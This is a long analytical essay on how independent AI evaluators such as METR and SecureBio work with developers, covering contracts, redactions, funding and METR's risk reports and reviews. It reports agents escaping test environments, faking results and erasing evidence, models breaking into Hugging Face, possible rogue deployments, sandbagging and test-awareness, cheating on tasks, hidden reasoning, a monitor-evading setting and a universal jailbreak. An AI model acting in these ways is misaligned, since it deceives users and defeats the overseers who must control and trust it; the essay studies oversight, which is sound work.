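Developers would share very little with an evaluator that leaked, and attackers do target METR. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key for public models, and later probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information either time. But secrecy also brings back the problem of the 2023 pilots, when the public could infer nothing from METR's silence. METR can use codenames during a test and still be open about it afterwards, if the agreement lets it publish.

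METR has also published proposals about what developers should give it. In July 2026 it set out how outsiders could investigate an incident in which an AI agent defied its users' or developers' intentions. Tom's Guide summarises METR's method as examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Interviews, especially without a manager present, might reveal things that transcripts of the agent's actions won't, such as that an engineer noticed something odd a month earlier but was too busy to follow it up.

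A proposal in October also covered models that have not yet caused any trouble. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes it as an attempt at a comprehensive method for understanding the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. METR wrote that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This would include the models' training code and the company's simulation tools.

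Access of this kind would let METR run experiments as well as read about them. An evaluator who suspects that one stage of training taught a model to hide its mistakes could repeat that stage with a change and see whether the behaviour disappears. With only the finished model, the evaluator could show that the behaviour exists but only guess at the cause. However, developers decide whether METR gets this access. When OpenAI announced its agreement with METR in November, it acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had outlined.

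### Are METR's people too close to Anthropic?

Some critics think METR's rules about money don't address the main problem, which is that its people and Anthropic's come from the same small community. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

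The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article in a conservative outlet, gives details taken from the New York Post. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose leader, Paul Christiano, had shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and worked with him at OpenAI. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had close ties at university to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Its chief scientist and several other staff came from Oxford, which the article calls an alleged hub for the movement. The article adds that Amodei's sister married Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving.

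Some of these facts matter much more than others. A degree from Oxford is irrelevant, and the marriage connects Anthropic to a funder that METR doesn't name among its supporters, although its list ends with "many others". Christiano's friendship with Amodei is more relevant, but METR left the Alignment Research Center in 2023. The people at METR and Anthropic do seem to share a view of which dangers matter most. This could make METR lenient towards colleagues it likes, or harsher than most outsiders would be, since people who expect a catastrophe tend to look hard for signs of one. I suspect it has a larger effect on what METR chooses to study, which is mainly loss of control and much less the harms that worry other critics of the industry.

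METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This addresses money but not friendships, for which METR relies on disclosure. A commenter on the essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* defends evaluators more broadly, arguing that financial regulators hire from Wall Street because the people who understand banks have mostly worked in them, and that AI expertise is just as scarce. The commenter would rather critics point to particular bad decisions than to personal connections, and thinks a much better objection is that evaluators may keep quiet for fear of losing access to models.

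METR's published work on Anthropic includes unfavourable findings, such as several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring and security systems that METR reported in March 2026. But companies are usually glad to hear about flaws they can fix, so a better test of METR's independence would be a finding that harmed Anthropic's business, for example by delaying a release.

### The open letter of September 2026

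In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies endorsed letting evaluators work inside their companies. The AI Evaluator Forum responded on 18 September with an open letter that set out five minimum conditions for such work to be credible. More than 100 people had signed by the time of the first news reports, and Transluce later counted more than 200. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Algorithmic Justice League's founder Joy Buolamwini, and staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio. All signed in a personal capacity.

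The letter begins with independence. Evaluators should have full editorial control, and should disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or offer any payment or reward that depends on the findings. The concern about other business comes from experience in older industries. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen sold consulting services to the energy company Enron while auditing its books, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator on the day the letter came out, would have trouble meeting the condition on other business because the two companies have a joint business group.

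The condition still allows a developer to pay for an evaluation, so it is looser than METR's rule and close to SecureBio's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds a requirement that evaluators not hold equity in the company they examine, which is not in the letter.

The signatories also want each company to admit several evaluators with different expertise, and to encourage them to publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff. An expert on viruses may know little about monitoring software, and any single organisation has blind spots. Having several evaluators may also give them some protection against pressure, because if a company drops a critical one, others inside can still notice. However, a company might give the best access to the least critical evaluators.

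The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to be transparent about their methods, findings, access and terms, and wants companies to narrow their non-disclosure agreements to allow this. Companies could ask for redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The redaction process would have a time limit, so that a company could not delay a report indefinitely. Evaluators would be able to speak promptly to the company's board without executives filtering the message. This would be useful when a danger is too urgent to wait for publication or too sensitive to publish.

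Another condition covers retaliation. An evaluator who expects a lawsuit or a loss of income after a critical report has a reason to write a milder one, so the letter calls for reasonable legal protection and for funding that would continue after unfavourable findings. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum. No single company could then punish an evaluator by cutting its fee, although the companies together might still prefer a fund that paid for lenient evaluators.

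Neither of the letter's examples of protection covers a company's easiest form of retaliation, which is not inviting the evaluator back. Bak-Coleman found the same gap in AEF-1.

Finally, the signatories ask for employee-level access. Evaluators should be able to use the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and to talk frankly with relevant employees one to one. Companies could make exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties. This standard avoids many arguments about what evaluators need, because the company has already decided what its own assessors need for the same work.

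The letter also presents embedding as an addition to other forms of oversight, including wider access for independent researchers. This caution is useful because a company could otherwise admit two or three chosen evaluators and tell everyone else that oversight was already taken care of.

### What an evaluator can do alone

Whether a rule protects an evaluator's judgement depends largely on who has to keep it. METR can refuse a donation on its own, but it can't interview an engineer without the company's permission. Some rules that seem to depend only on the evaluator's integrity also need the company's consent, such as honesty about poor access, which a confidentiality agreement can forbid. Reuters saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's agreement.

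| Rule | Can the evaluator keep it alone? | What the developer must agree to |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse company money, or any payment that depends on results | Yes | Nothing |
| Disclose donors, friendships and job offers | Mostly | Not to keep the relationship itself secret |
| Keep some test questions private | Yes, if the evaluator owns the test | Nothing |
| Tell readers how much time and access it had | Only if the contract allows it | Publication of the terms |
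| Publish its own report and control the text | No | Publication, with narrow grounds for redaction |
| Test a copy of the model without safeguards | No | Providing the copy |
| Examine internal systems and interview staff privately | No | Employee-level access |
| Work without fear of retaliation | No | A safe harbour and secure funding |

An evaluator can always turn down the work, and this is its main bargaining power over the rules it can't keep without the developer's cooperation. SecureBio reserves the right to decline or change an evaluation if there is too little protection against harmful use of its tests. It doesn't say the same about evaluations where the developer offers too little time or access. If an evaluator refuses, the public may get no outside test, or one by somebody less careful. Refusing would work better if the Forum's members did it together, but they would first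 have to agree on the least they will accept, and AEF-1 as SecureBio applies it allows each of them to accept four days for an evaluation and disclose that.

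## Rules that AI developers have written for evaluators

AI developers have published their own accounts of how outside evaluations should work. The main ones are an industry body's August 2025 report and two OpenAI documents from May and September 2026. These contain plenty of sensible advice about testing models, but much less about what happens when an evaluator and a developer disagree.

### The Frontier Model Forum's report

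The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the Forum's member AI companies use, or have considered using, outside evaluators. Evaluators can confirm a developer's work by rerunning its tests or checking whether its evidence supports its conclusions. They can also study the model with their own methods, or provide expertise the company lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons. In that last role, they mostly help the developer rather than check its work.

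The report describes what each kind of work can miss. For example, someone who reviews only a company's documents learns which safeguards the company meant to build, which may differ from those it built.

The Forum's qualifiers weaken its recommendations. It wants "fit-for-purpose" assessments "where appropriate", but its report doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, so in practice the developer does. The Forum also says that a version of the model with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful" to an evaluator, whereas SecureBio routinely asks for such a version.

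The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving evaluators "only the minimum information necessary". This is normal security practice, but an evaluator often can't tell what is necessary until it has looked around. When METR worked inside Anthropic, it found that one obscure software setting could hide agent traffic from the monitor. A developer following the Forum's recommendation would have needed to know already that the setting mattered in order to share it.

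The Forum's way of deciding how much outside testing a model needs is also somewhat circular. It suggests that a targeted check may be enough for a model that is far from having dangerous capabilities, but the company's own staff usually measure how far away the model is. If their tests underestimate its capabilities, the company may order less outside testing when it is most needed.

The report lists "independence of judgment" among the features of a good assessment, but it mostly discusses independence of method, meaning that evaluators use different tests from the developer's. It even allows a company's own employees, who can be useful but are not a third party, to do some of this work if they are sufficiently independent of the internal testing team.

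None of this binds the Forum's members. The report describes "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards", because no standards existed. That reason was fair in August 2025, four months before AEF-1 came out. The Forum left funding and the sharing of findings to future work.

### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers a narrower subject, how to get a valid test result, and the narrower focus makes it better. Much of the advice concerns the harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep track of its work and retry after mistakes. A model may finish a long task in one harness and fail it in another. OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to explain whether they are measuring the most a model can do, comparing it with other models or testing its safeguards, since each needs a different set-up.

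Its examples show how much these choices affect results. When Britain's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, METR cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

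Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it had reason to think that a high score might block its release. It didn't, but in 52% of these tests its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave when it didn't suspect a test.

Much of this advice goes against OpenAI's commercial interests. Better harnesses and bigger budgets tend to make a model look more dangerous, yet OpenAI calls it a "measurement failure" when an evaluator needlessly fails to draw out an ability. OpenAI also chose some unflattering examples, including a universal jailbreak (a single method of attack) that got GPT-5.5 to help with every malicious hacking request in a test.

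But an evaluator that builds its own harness, runs the model on a large budget and reads the transcripts for signs of cheating may need weeks, and OpenAI's playbook sets no minimum period. SecureBio had four business days to test Astra. By OpenAI's reasoning, a test that short might establish only a lower bound on what the model can do.

OpenAI's own commitments are modest. It shares advice on getting the best performance from its models, and it provides their written reasoning where this is needed to detect deception and similar behaviour. In return, it asks evaluators who test capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its coding agent. It also lists details that future standards should require in evaluators' reports, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", but doesn't specify whose concerns count.

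The playbook also doesn't cover who picks the evaluator, who pays, or who controls the text of the report. That omission is forgivable in a non-binding guide to methods, but it would matter more in an official standard, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents the playbook as groundwork for one. A standard based only on the playbook would require an evaluator to disclose how many tokens it had used, but not that the developer had cut a paragraph from its report.

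### OpenAI's contracts and September principles

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already revealed more about control, as it includes excerpts from the company's contracts with evaluators. Unlike the playbook, these terms are binding, and they place most of the duties on the evaluator.

Under one excerpt, an evaluator may publish research based on its work if the use is not commercial, the text reveals no confidential information and OpenAI has approved it in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date, and anything the evaluator produced using that model. The definition applies to each version of a model separately. Evaluators often test early versions, so their findings could remain confidential even after OpenAI had released a closely related version. Under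 another excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, but not those for trade secrets.

The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an evaluator bound by this clause would probably need OpenAI's permission to tell readers how many days of access it had been promised.

OpenAI has used these powers less harshly than the wording allows. For example, it approved METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on o1. But readers see only what OpenAI approved, so they can't tell whether it blocked anything. OpenAI also offers to pay every evaluator, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It promises that payment never depends on the results.

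An earlier OpenAI project is worth copying. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible and asked outsiders to review the experiment. It then recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. OpenAI still made the decision, but the record made it harder to ignore good advice quietly.

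On 22 September 2026, OpenAI published a broader statement by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the statement names four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. One area is the safety case, a structured argument that a company is managing the risks of some activity adequately. OpenAI wants evaluators to check whether its staff kept to the conditions in a safety case and whether its training methods reward deception, which they could not learn by testing only the finished model.

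Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the other areas as safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious incidents of misaligned behaviour. It also reports that several assessments could run in parallel for weeks or months. Under the principles, the developer and evaluator should define and agree on each assessment request, and access should be proportionate, within legal, security and intellectual property limits. OpenAI also wants evaluators to be able to "reach their own conclusions about the effectiveness of our safeguards". Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

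A request is less restrictive than the written approval in the 2025 contracts, because an evaluator can turn it down. However, an evaluator may be free to reach its own conclusions but not to publish them. "Proportionate" is also about as open to argument as "where appropriate".

Agreeing on the scope in advance protects an evaluator against later cuts to it, but it can also restrict what the evaluator may examine. If the evaluator notices a suspicious log unrelated to the agreed questions, the developer can cite the agreement to refuse access. A good contract would need a quick way to widen the scope.

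Evaluators cannot enforce the September document because it is only a published statement, although OpenAI has linked its assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In November, OpenAI said that there were no standards for embedded evaluations, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 had already proposed minimum conditions for embedding evaluators, so it would have been more accurate to say that the industry had not agreed on a standard.

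### How the developers' rules compare with AEF-1

The table compares these documents with AEF-1 as SecureBio applies it. The last column combines OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts with its September 2026 principles.

| Question | AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Frontier Model Forum's report | OpenAI's playbook | OpenAI's contracts (2025) and principles (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer, but the evaluator can decline | The developer | Silent | OpenAI invites evaluators (2025) |
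| Who sets the scope? | The two sides negotiate; the evaluator chooses its methods and discloses poor access | Mostly the developer, though evaluators choose their methods in open-ended tests | Silent, apart from the request for a baseline test in Codex | Both sides agree on it (2026) |
| Who pays? | The developer or others, but never depending on results | Left to future work | Silent | OpenAI offers to pay, never depending on results (2025) |
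| Who controls the conclusions? | The evaluator | Calls for independent judgement, with no rule about the text | Silent | The evaluator reaches its own (2026); OpenAI approves publications (2025) |
| Who decides on redactions? | The developer can point out confidential information but can't hide bad results | Silent | Allows for confidentiality without naming who decides | OpenAI, through its power of approval (2025); developers can request them (2026) |
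| What happens after a breach? | No known penalty; the evaluator can disclose poor access | Silent | Silent | No remedy in the contract excerpts (2025) |

AI developers and evaluators agree on more than their public arguments suggest. OpenAI and SecureBio both reject fees that depend on the findings, and both want reports to state exactly which version of a model the evaluator tested and how. OpenAI gave some evaluators versions of GPT-5 with and without safeguards, as SecureBio asks developers to do. Neither side thinks evaluators should publish everything they see.

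The clearest conflict is over the final text. AEF-1 leaves it to the evaluator, but OpenAI's 2025 contracts require OpenAI's approval. The documents also differ on time, since AEF-1 specifies 20 business days and the industry report and the playbook give no figure.

All of the documents are weakest on the bottom row. If a developer cuts off access early, supplies the wrong version of a model or sits on a draft for months, the industry report, the playbook and the contract excerpts give the evaluator no remedy. AEF-1 at least lets the evaluator tell readers, if its contract allows. A modest clause could improve on this by extending the testing period by a day for each day of access that the developer failed to provide, and delaying the release to match. Developers would strongly object to delaying the release, but without the delay the extra days of testing might come too late to affect it.

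### Why developers want limits

The most obvious reason for secrecy is to protect trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum singles out training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without paying for it and train away its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want much stronger outside auditing than exists now but agree that many details should stay confidential. They see this as a reason to have auditors, who can examine private evidence and publish conclusions that the public can rely on. The need for secrecy therefore supports giving a few trusted people extensive access at least as strongly as it supports limiting what everyone sees.

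Developers also worry about security. Every evaluator with special access gives attackers another target, as the theft of METR's key showed. The tests themselves can be dangerous, because evaluators sometimes want to give a model internet access or switch off its safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a review of how it handles such requests, isolates the tests and decides when to stop them. These concerns are hard to dismiss as an excuse, because the Hugging Face break-in had just shown what a model can do after escaping a test environment.

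Some findings are dangerous to publish. People could follow a detailed account of how to get around a safeguard, so it makes sense to let the developer fix the problem first. Security researchers commonly do this for ordinary software, often with a deadline of around 90 days so that a slow fix can't delay the report indefinitely.

Few organisations can do this work, so competing developers rely on the same ones. Both METR and SecureBio have worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher who has studied one company's training methods will still know them when working with a competitor, and could reveal something just by asking an unusually well-informed question. OpenAI's contract excerpts forbid evaluators to use its confidential information for anything except their work for OpenAI. METR's codenames and restricted teams also help. Banning evaluators from working with competing developers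 would go too far, because it would leave each evaluator dependent on one developer and make it harder to compare companies.

These are good reasons to remove particular facts from a report, but they don't justify a veto over the whole text or keeping secret how many days an evaluator had. OpenAI also defends its review as a check on factual accuracy, and developers will certainly catch some mistakes this way. But a developer could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft and, if the evaluator disagreed, publishing a reply.

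## METR's 2026 risk assessment of four AI companies

In early 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, under agreements that let the companies comment on a draft of the public report but not block it. METR published the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May. In its summary, METR acknowledges that it needed to stay on good terms with the companies and explains how this affected the work.

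### How the assessment worked

METR had announced the plan in its *Progress Report* (2025) the previous autumn. It wanted to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, repeat the assessment periodically and combine the results to describe the industry. This approach suits the danger METR was studying, that a company could lose control of AI agents it uses internally.

The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) first helped METR structure and negotiate agreements with the companies. Each company then gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR also asked for non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. The assessment covered the period from 16 February to 16 March.

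METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In the MirrorCode benchmark, agents had to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and they succeeded with some that would take a person weeks.

METR next wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which non-public information about itself METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report, which runs to more than 300 pages. METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, to notify them rather than to seek their approval. It made minor edits in response, to correct details or add information.

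In a thread reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote that the companies "had no editorial control". This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which required METR to submit its reports for approval. But Anthropic had the right to veto METR's later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October.

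### What METR concluded

METR asked whether a company's internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate autonomously without the company's knowledge or permission. After weighing the agents' means, motive and opportunity, METR concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

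The report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped from test environments, and others faked results or tried to hide what they had done. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* describes an OpenAI agent that ignored an instruction to use particular software and then added code to erase the evidence. METR found that agents routinely behaved deceptively or overreached when they faced hard tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, however, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

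### The silent exit

Each company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved non-public information for the report. Companies gave that approval after METR had prepared its private reports, so a company could have left silently because it disliked METR's assessment of it. After giving approval, a company could no longer leave silently and had no right to stop METR from publishing.

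Because companies could withdraw silently, readers can't tell whether any did. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst private reports had left, readers would have taken the report on the remaining four as a fair picture of the industry, when it covered only the companies content to appear in it. There is no evidence that this happened. METR lists Amazon, along with the four companies in the May report, among those with which it has piloted risk assessments, but the report doesn't cover Amazon. The explanation is probably innocent, such as a separate project at another time, but readers can't be sure that Amazon didn't withdraw.

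This is weaker than the exit clause Charnock and colleagues discuss, which would at least let the public know that a review had taken place.

METR's best defence for offering the option to withdraw is that four companies might not have taken part without it. Nobody had run such an exercise before, and a company's lawyers would be nervous about giving an outsider its best internal model and a great deal of private information if it couldn't withdraw. Four competing companies did take part, and the report contains plenty that they can't have liked.

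The option to leave could have influenced the work even if no company used it. A report on the whole industry loses much of its value if a leading company drops out, so METR had a reason to keep all four companies satisfied until each had approved its information. METR hasn't reported any threats to leave, but a company wouldn't have needed to make one, since both sides knew the terms.

In the next round, METR could publish the list of participants at the start and make any withdrawal public. Some companies might refuse to join on those terms, which would be a loss. But the companies now know what the process involves, so they have less reason to fear it than they did in February.

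### What METR held back

METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies" and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way. METR takes no money from AI companies, so the pressure came from its need for access. A commenter on METR's summary thought that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That's probably right, though the companies also benefit, including by getting credit for taking part.

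The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, including information that was merely embarrassing rather than a trade secret. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting these requests. It told readers about a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

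Anonymising a finding usually loses less information than deleting it. If METR reports that an agent at an unnamed company escaped from a test environment, readers still learn that such escapes happen, but they can't ask the company how it responded.

METR was more specific about redactions in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. When a reader asked, METR staff member Sato listed what was missing: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. The summary of the 2026 pilot has only a general statement that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to the conclusions. A list of the kinds of material each company removed would have been much more informative without revealing secrets.

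METR also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Each of these cuts is easy to defend, because a weak claim about a side issue doesn't belong in a report on catastrophic risk. But if an evaluator cuts weak criticism and keeps equally weak praise, the report as a whole will be too favourable to the companies. METR doesn't say that it kept weak praise, but it would be useful to know whether it looked for any.

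Finally, METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. There is a decent case for this, because the incidents came partly from companies' private disclosures. A company that searched its logs carefully and reported everything would look worse than one that had barely looked, so ranking companies on those numbers would penalise honest reporting. The count of 44 also depends on how hard people looked, so it doesn't measure how often agents misbehave.

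Still, the lack of comparisons removes one of the main ways a report could change a company's behaviour. If three companies have decent safeguards and one doesn't, a finding about "the industry" blames all four. Customers can't tell which company to avoid, and the careless company's own staff can't point to the better ones. METR could have compared the companies on something less distorting, such as how much access each one gave.

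### How much readers could check

METR says it stands by its claims and conclusions despite all this. Readers can check some of its reasoning by looking up the incidents it took from system cards, repeating some of its tests on public models, and judging whether the evidence it printed supports its conclusions. But much of that evidence was already public, often because a company had chosen to publish it. The new material is the hardest to check, because it came from internal models that outsiders can't run and from information that only the companies hold.

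The companies also provide a partial check. Each saw a draft and could recognise mistakes about itself, so METR would have had trouble exaggerating without someone objecting. No company had a similar reason to object if METR was too lenient.

This matters more for the reassuring half of METR's conclusion than the alarming half. A handful of well-documented incidents is enough to show that agents sometimes deceive people or exceed their instructions, and leaving out ten others would hardly change that. But the claim that agents couldn't have sustained a large rogue deployment depends partly on what METR didn't find. METR lists "noteworthy absences of evidence" among the things it considered, and these are reassuring only if the evidence would have reached METR had it existed. One serious incident that a company failed to notice, or chose not to mention, could undermine the claim without readers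 knowing.

In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which gives some support to METR's view that the danger was growing. However, some of those models were newer than the ones METR had tested, so the break-in doesn't establish whether METR was right about February and March.

METR's conclusions probably reflect what its staff believed. Its admissions are evidence of this, since an evaluator that wanted only to please the companies would be unlikely to volunteer them. But honesty can't make up for information METR never received, and readers have to trust its judgement about how much the redactions mattered.

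### Controlling evidence and controlling conclusions

The statement that companies "had no editorial control" is true of METR's conclusions but not of all its evidence. A company that controls only the evidence cannot make an evaluator replace "the safeguards are inadequate" with "the safeguards could be improved", but it can remove examples that would have persuaded readers that the safeguards are inadequate.

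Readers who already trust METR lose little from this, because METR saw the examples and still holds the view. But readers who suspect that METR is alarmist, or too close to the companies, now have only its word, and they are often the people an evaluator most needs to convince.

METR later studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff between mid-August and late October 2026. In November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

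METR also concluded that it had seen no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. That conclusion was published, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A reader who expects a shortage of computing power to slow the acceleration therefore can't tell whether METR considered this and found a convincing answer or missed something.

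The redactions kept readers from seeing the full evidence, whether or not Anthropic had a good reason for them. It may have had one, since an account of what does and doesn't slow down its research would be valuable to any competitor. The redactions also gave Anthropic an advantage in commenting on the assessment, because it could see all the evidence and choose which parts to publish in its own analysis. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that analysis would follow within weeks, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. He may well be right, since METR's own team had disagreements and its estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

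METR did at least warn readers that the report was missing some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, so they could give it less weight than a complete one.

A company that controls the evidence can also end up controlling the conclusions. A claim may be easy to defend with the company's logs but very hard to defend in public after the company has redacted them. A careful evaluator may then drop the claim, and the company would have removed an unwelcome conclusion without asking for a change. METR hasn't described such a case in the pilot, but its practice of leaving out unflattering claims that weren't solidly defensible shows how one could arise.

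The agreements could reduce this risk by letting a government institute or another evaluator read METR's existing private reports in confidence and state publicly whether METR's conclusions follow from the full evidence. The companies would have to trust one more organisation with their secrets, but not publish them.

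## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR chose the question, gathered the evidence and wrote the conclusions for the *Frontier Risk Report*. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR instead checks Anthropic's written argument that the risk from Anthropic's models is low. METR published five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed each time that the risk was low, but it often strongly criticised Anthropic's evidence.

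### The 2025 pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considers whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report as practice for duties it might later take on under its safety policy. The report covers nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and concludes that the risk was very low but not negligible. According to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, this was the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

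METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about two months. METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from tests of the model's behaviour. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that there was no known reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent.

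Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on Opus 4 to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. A model penalised for writing down bad intentions may stop writing them down but still have them, and Anthropic's argument relied partly on Opus 4 being unable to hide its reasoning during complex tasks. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

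METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, which is a good way to catch a company misleading its reviewer. Anthropic allowed private one-to-one interviews, but METR had completed only one by the time it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on trust, and that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

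Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, which helps readers because they can't see the removed text themselves. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and justified. Only a few mattered to its assessment, mainly an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the estimate but recommended summarising what was missing, and Anthropic then told readers that METR had seen it.

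METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 might act on bad motives without spelling them out, because some decisions are too simple to need written reasoning. METR thought this unlikely and agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, but the published version had 3 and 9. Anthropic had fixed some problems in its report and answered others privately, so readers couldn't tell what most of the removed criticisms were.

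### Claude Opus 4.6

METR solved that problem in March 2026 by publishing two versions of its next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). One covers the report as METR received it on 11 February, and the other covers Anthropic's revision of 3 March. METR listed the issues it had dropped and recommended the first version to readers. This let Anthropic correct its mistakes without hiding them from readers.

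METR saw five redacted passages and another internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR again found the redactions reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included other information it had shared only privately. This is a sizeable gap because omissions, unlike redactions, aren't visible in the text.

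One omission concerned SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without anyone noticing. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments with the test had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's abilities, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected problems.

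METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its biggest objection was that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios and behave better in them. It also listed bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, such as cheating in more than 10% of runs on one set of METR's long software tasks. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment, and METR recorded its view of that claim as "Uncertain".

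METR's updated review dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. In one of these, METR had objected that Anthropic looked for the source of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success, when such goals could also arise in earlier training on text. After Anthropic's revision, METR moved from "Mostly agree" to "Agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. METR was still uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide them.

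Anthropic had the right to veto the review, and METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. But METR could tell people at any point that it was reviewing the report. If it had done so and no review had appeared, people could have asked why. That is better than the silent exit in the pilot METR was running with four companies at the same time.

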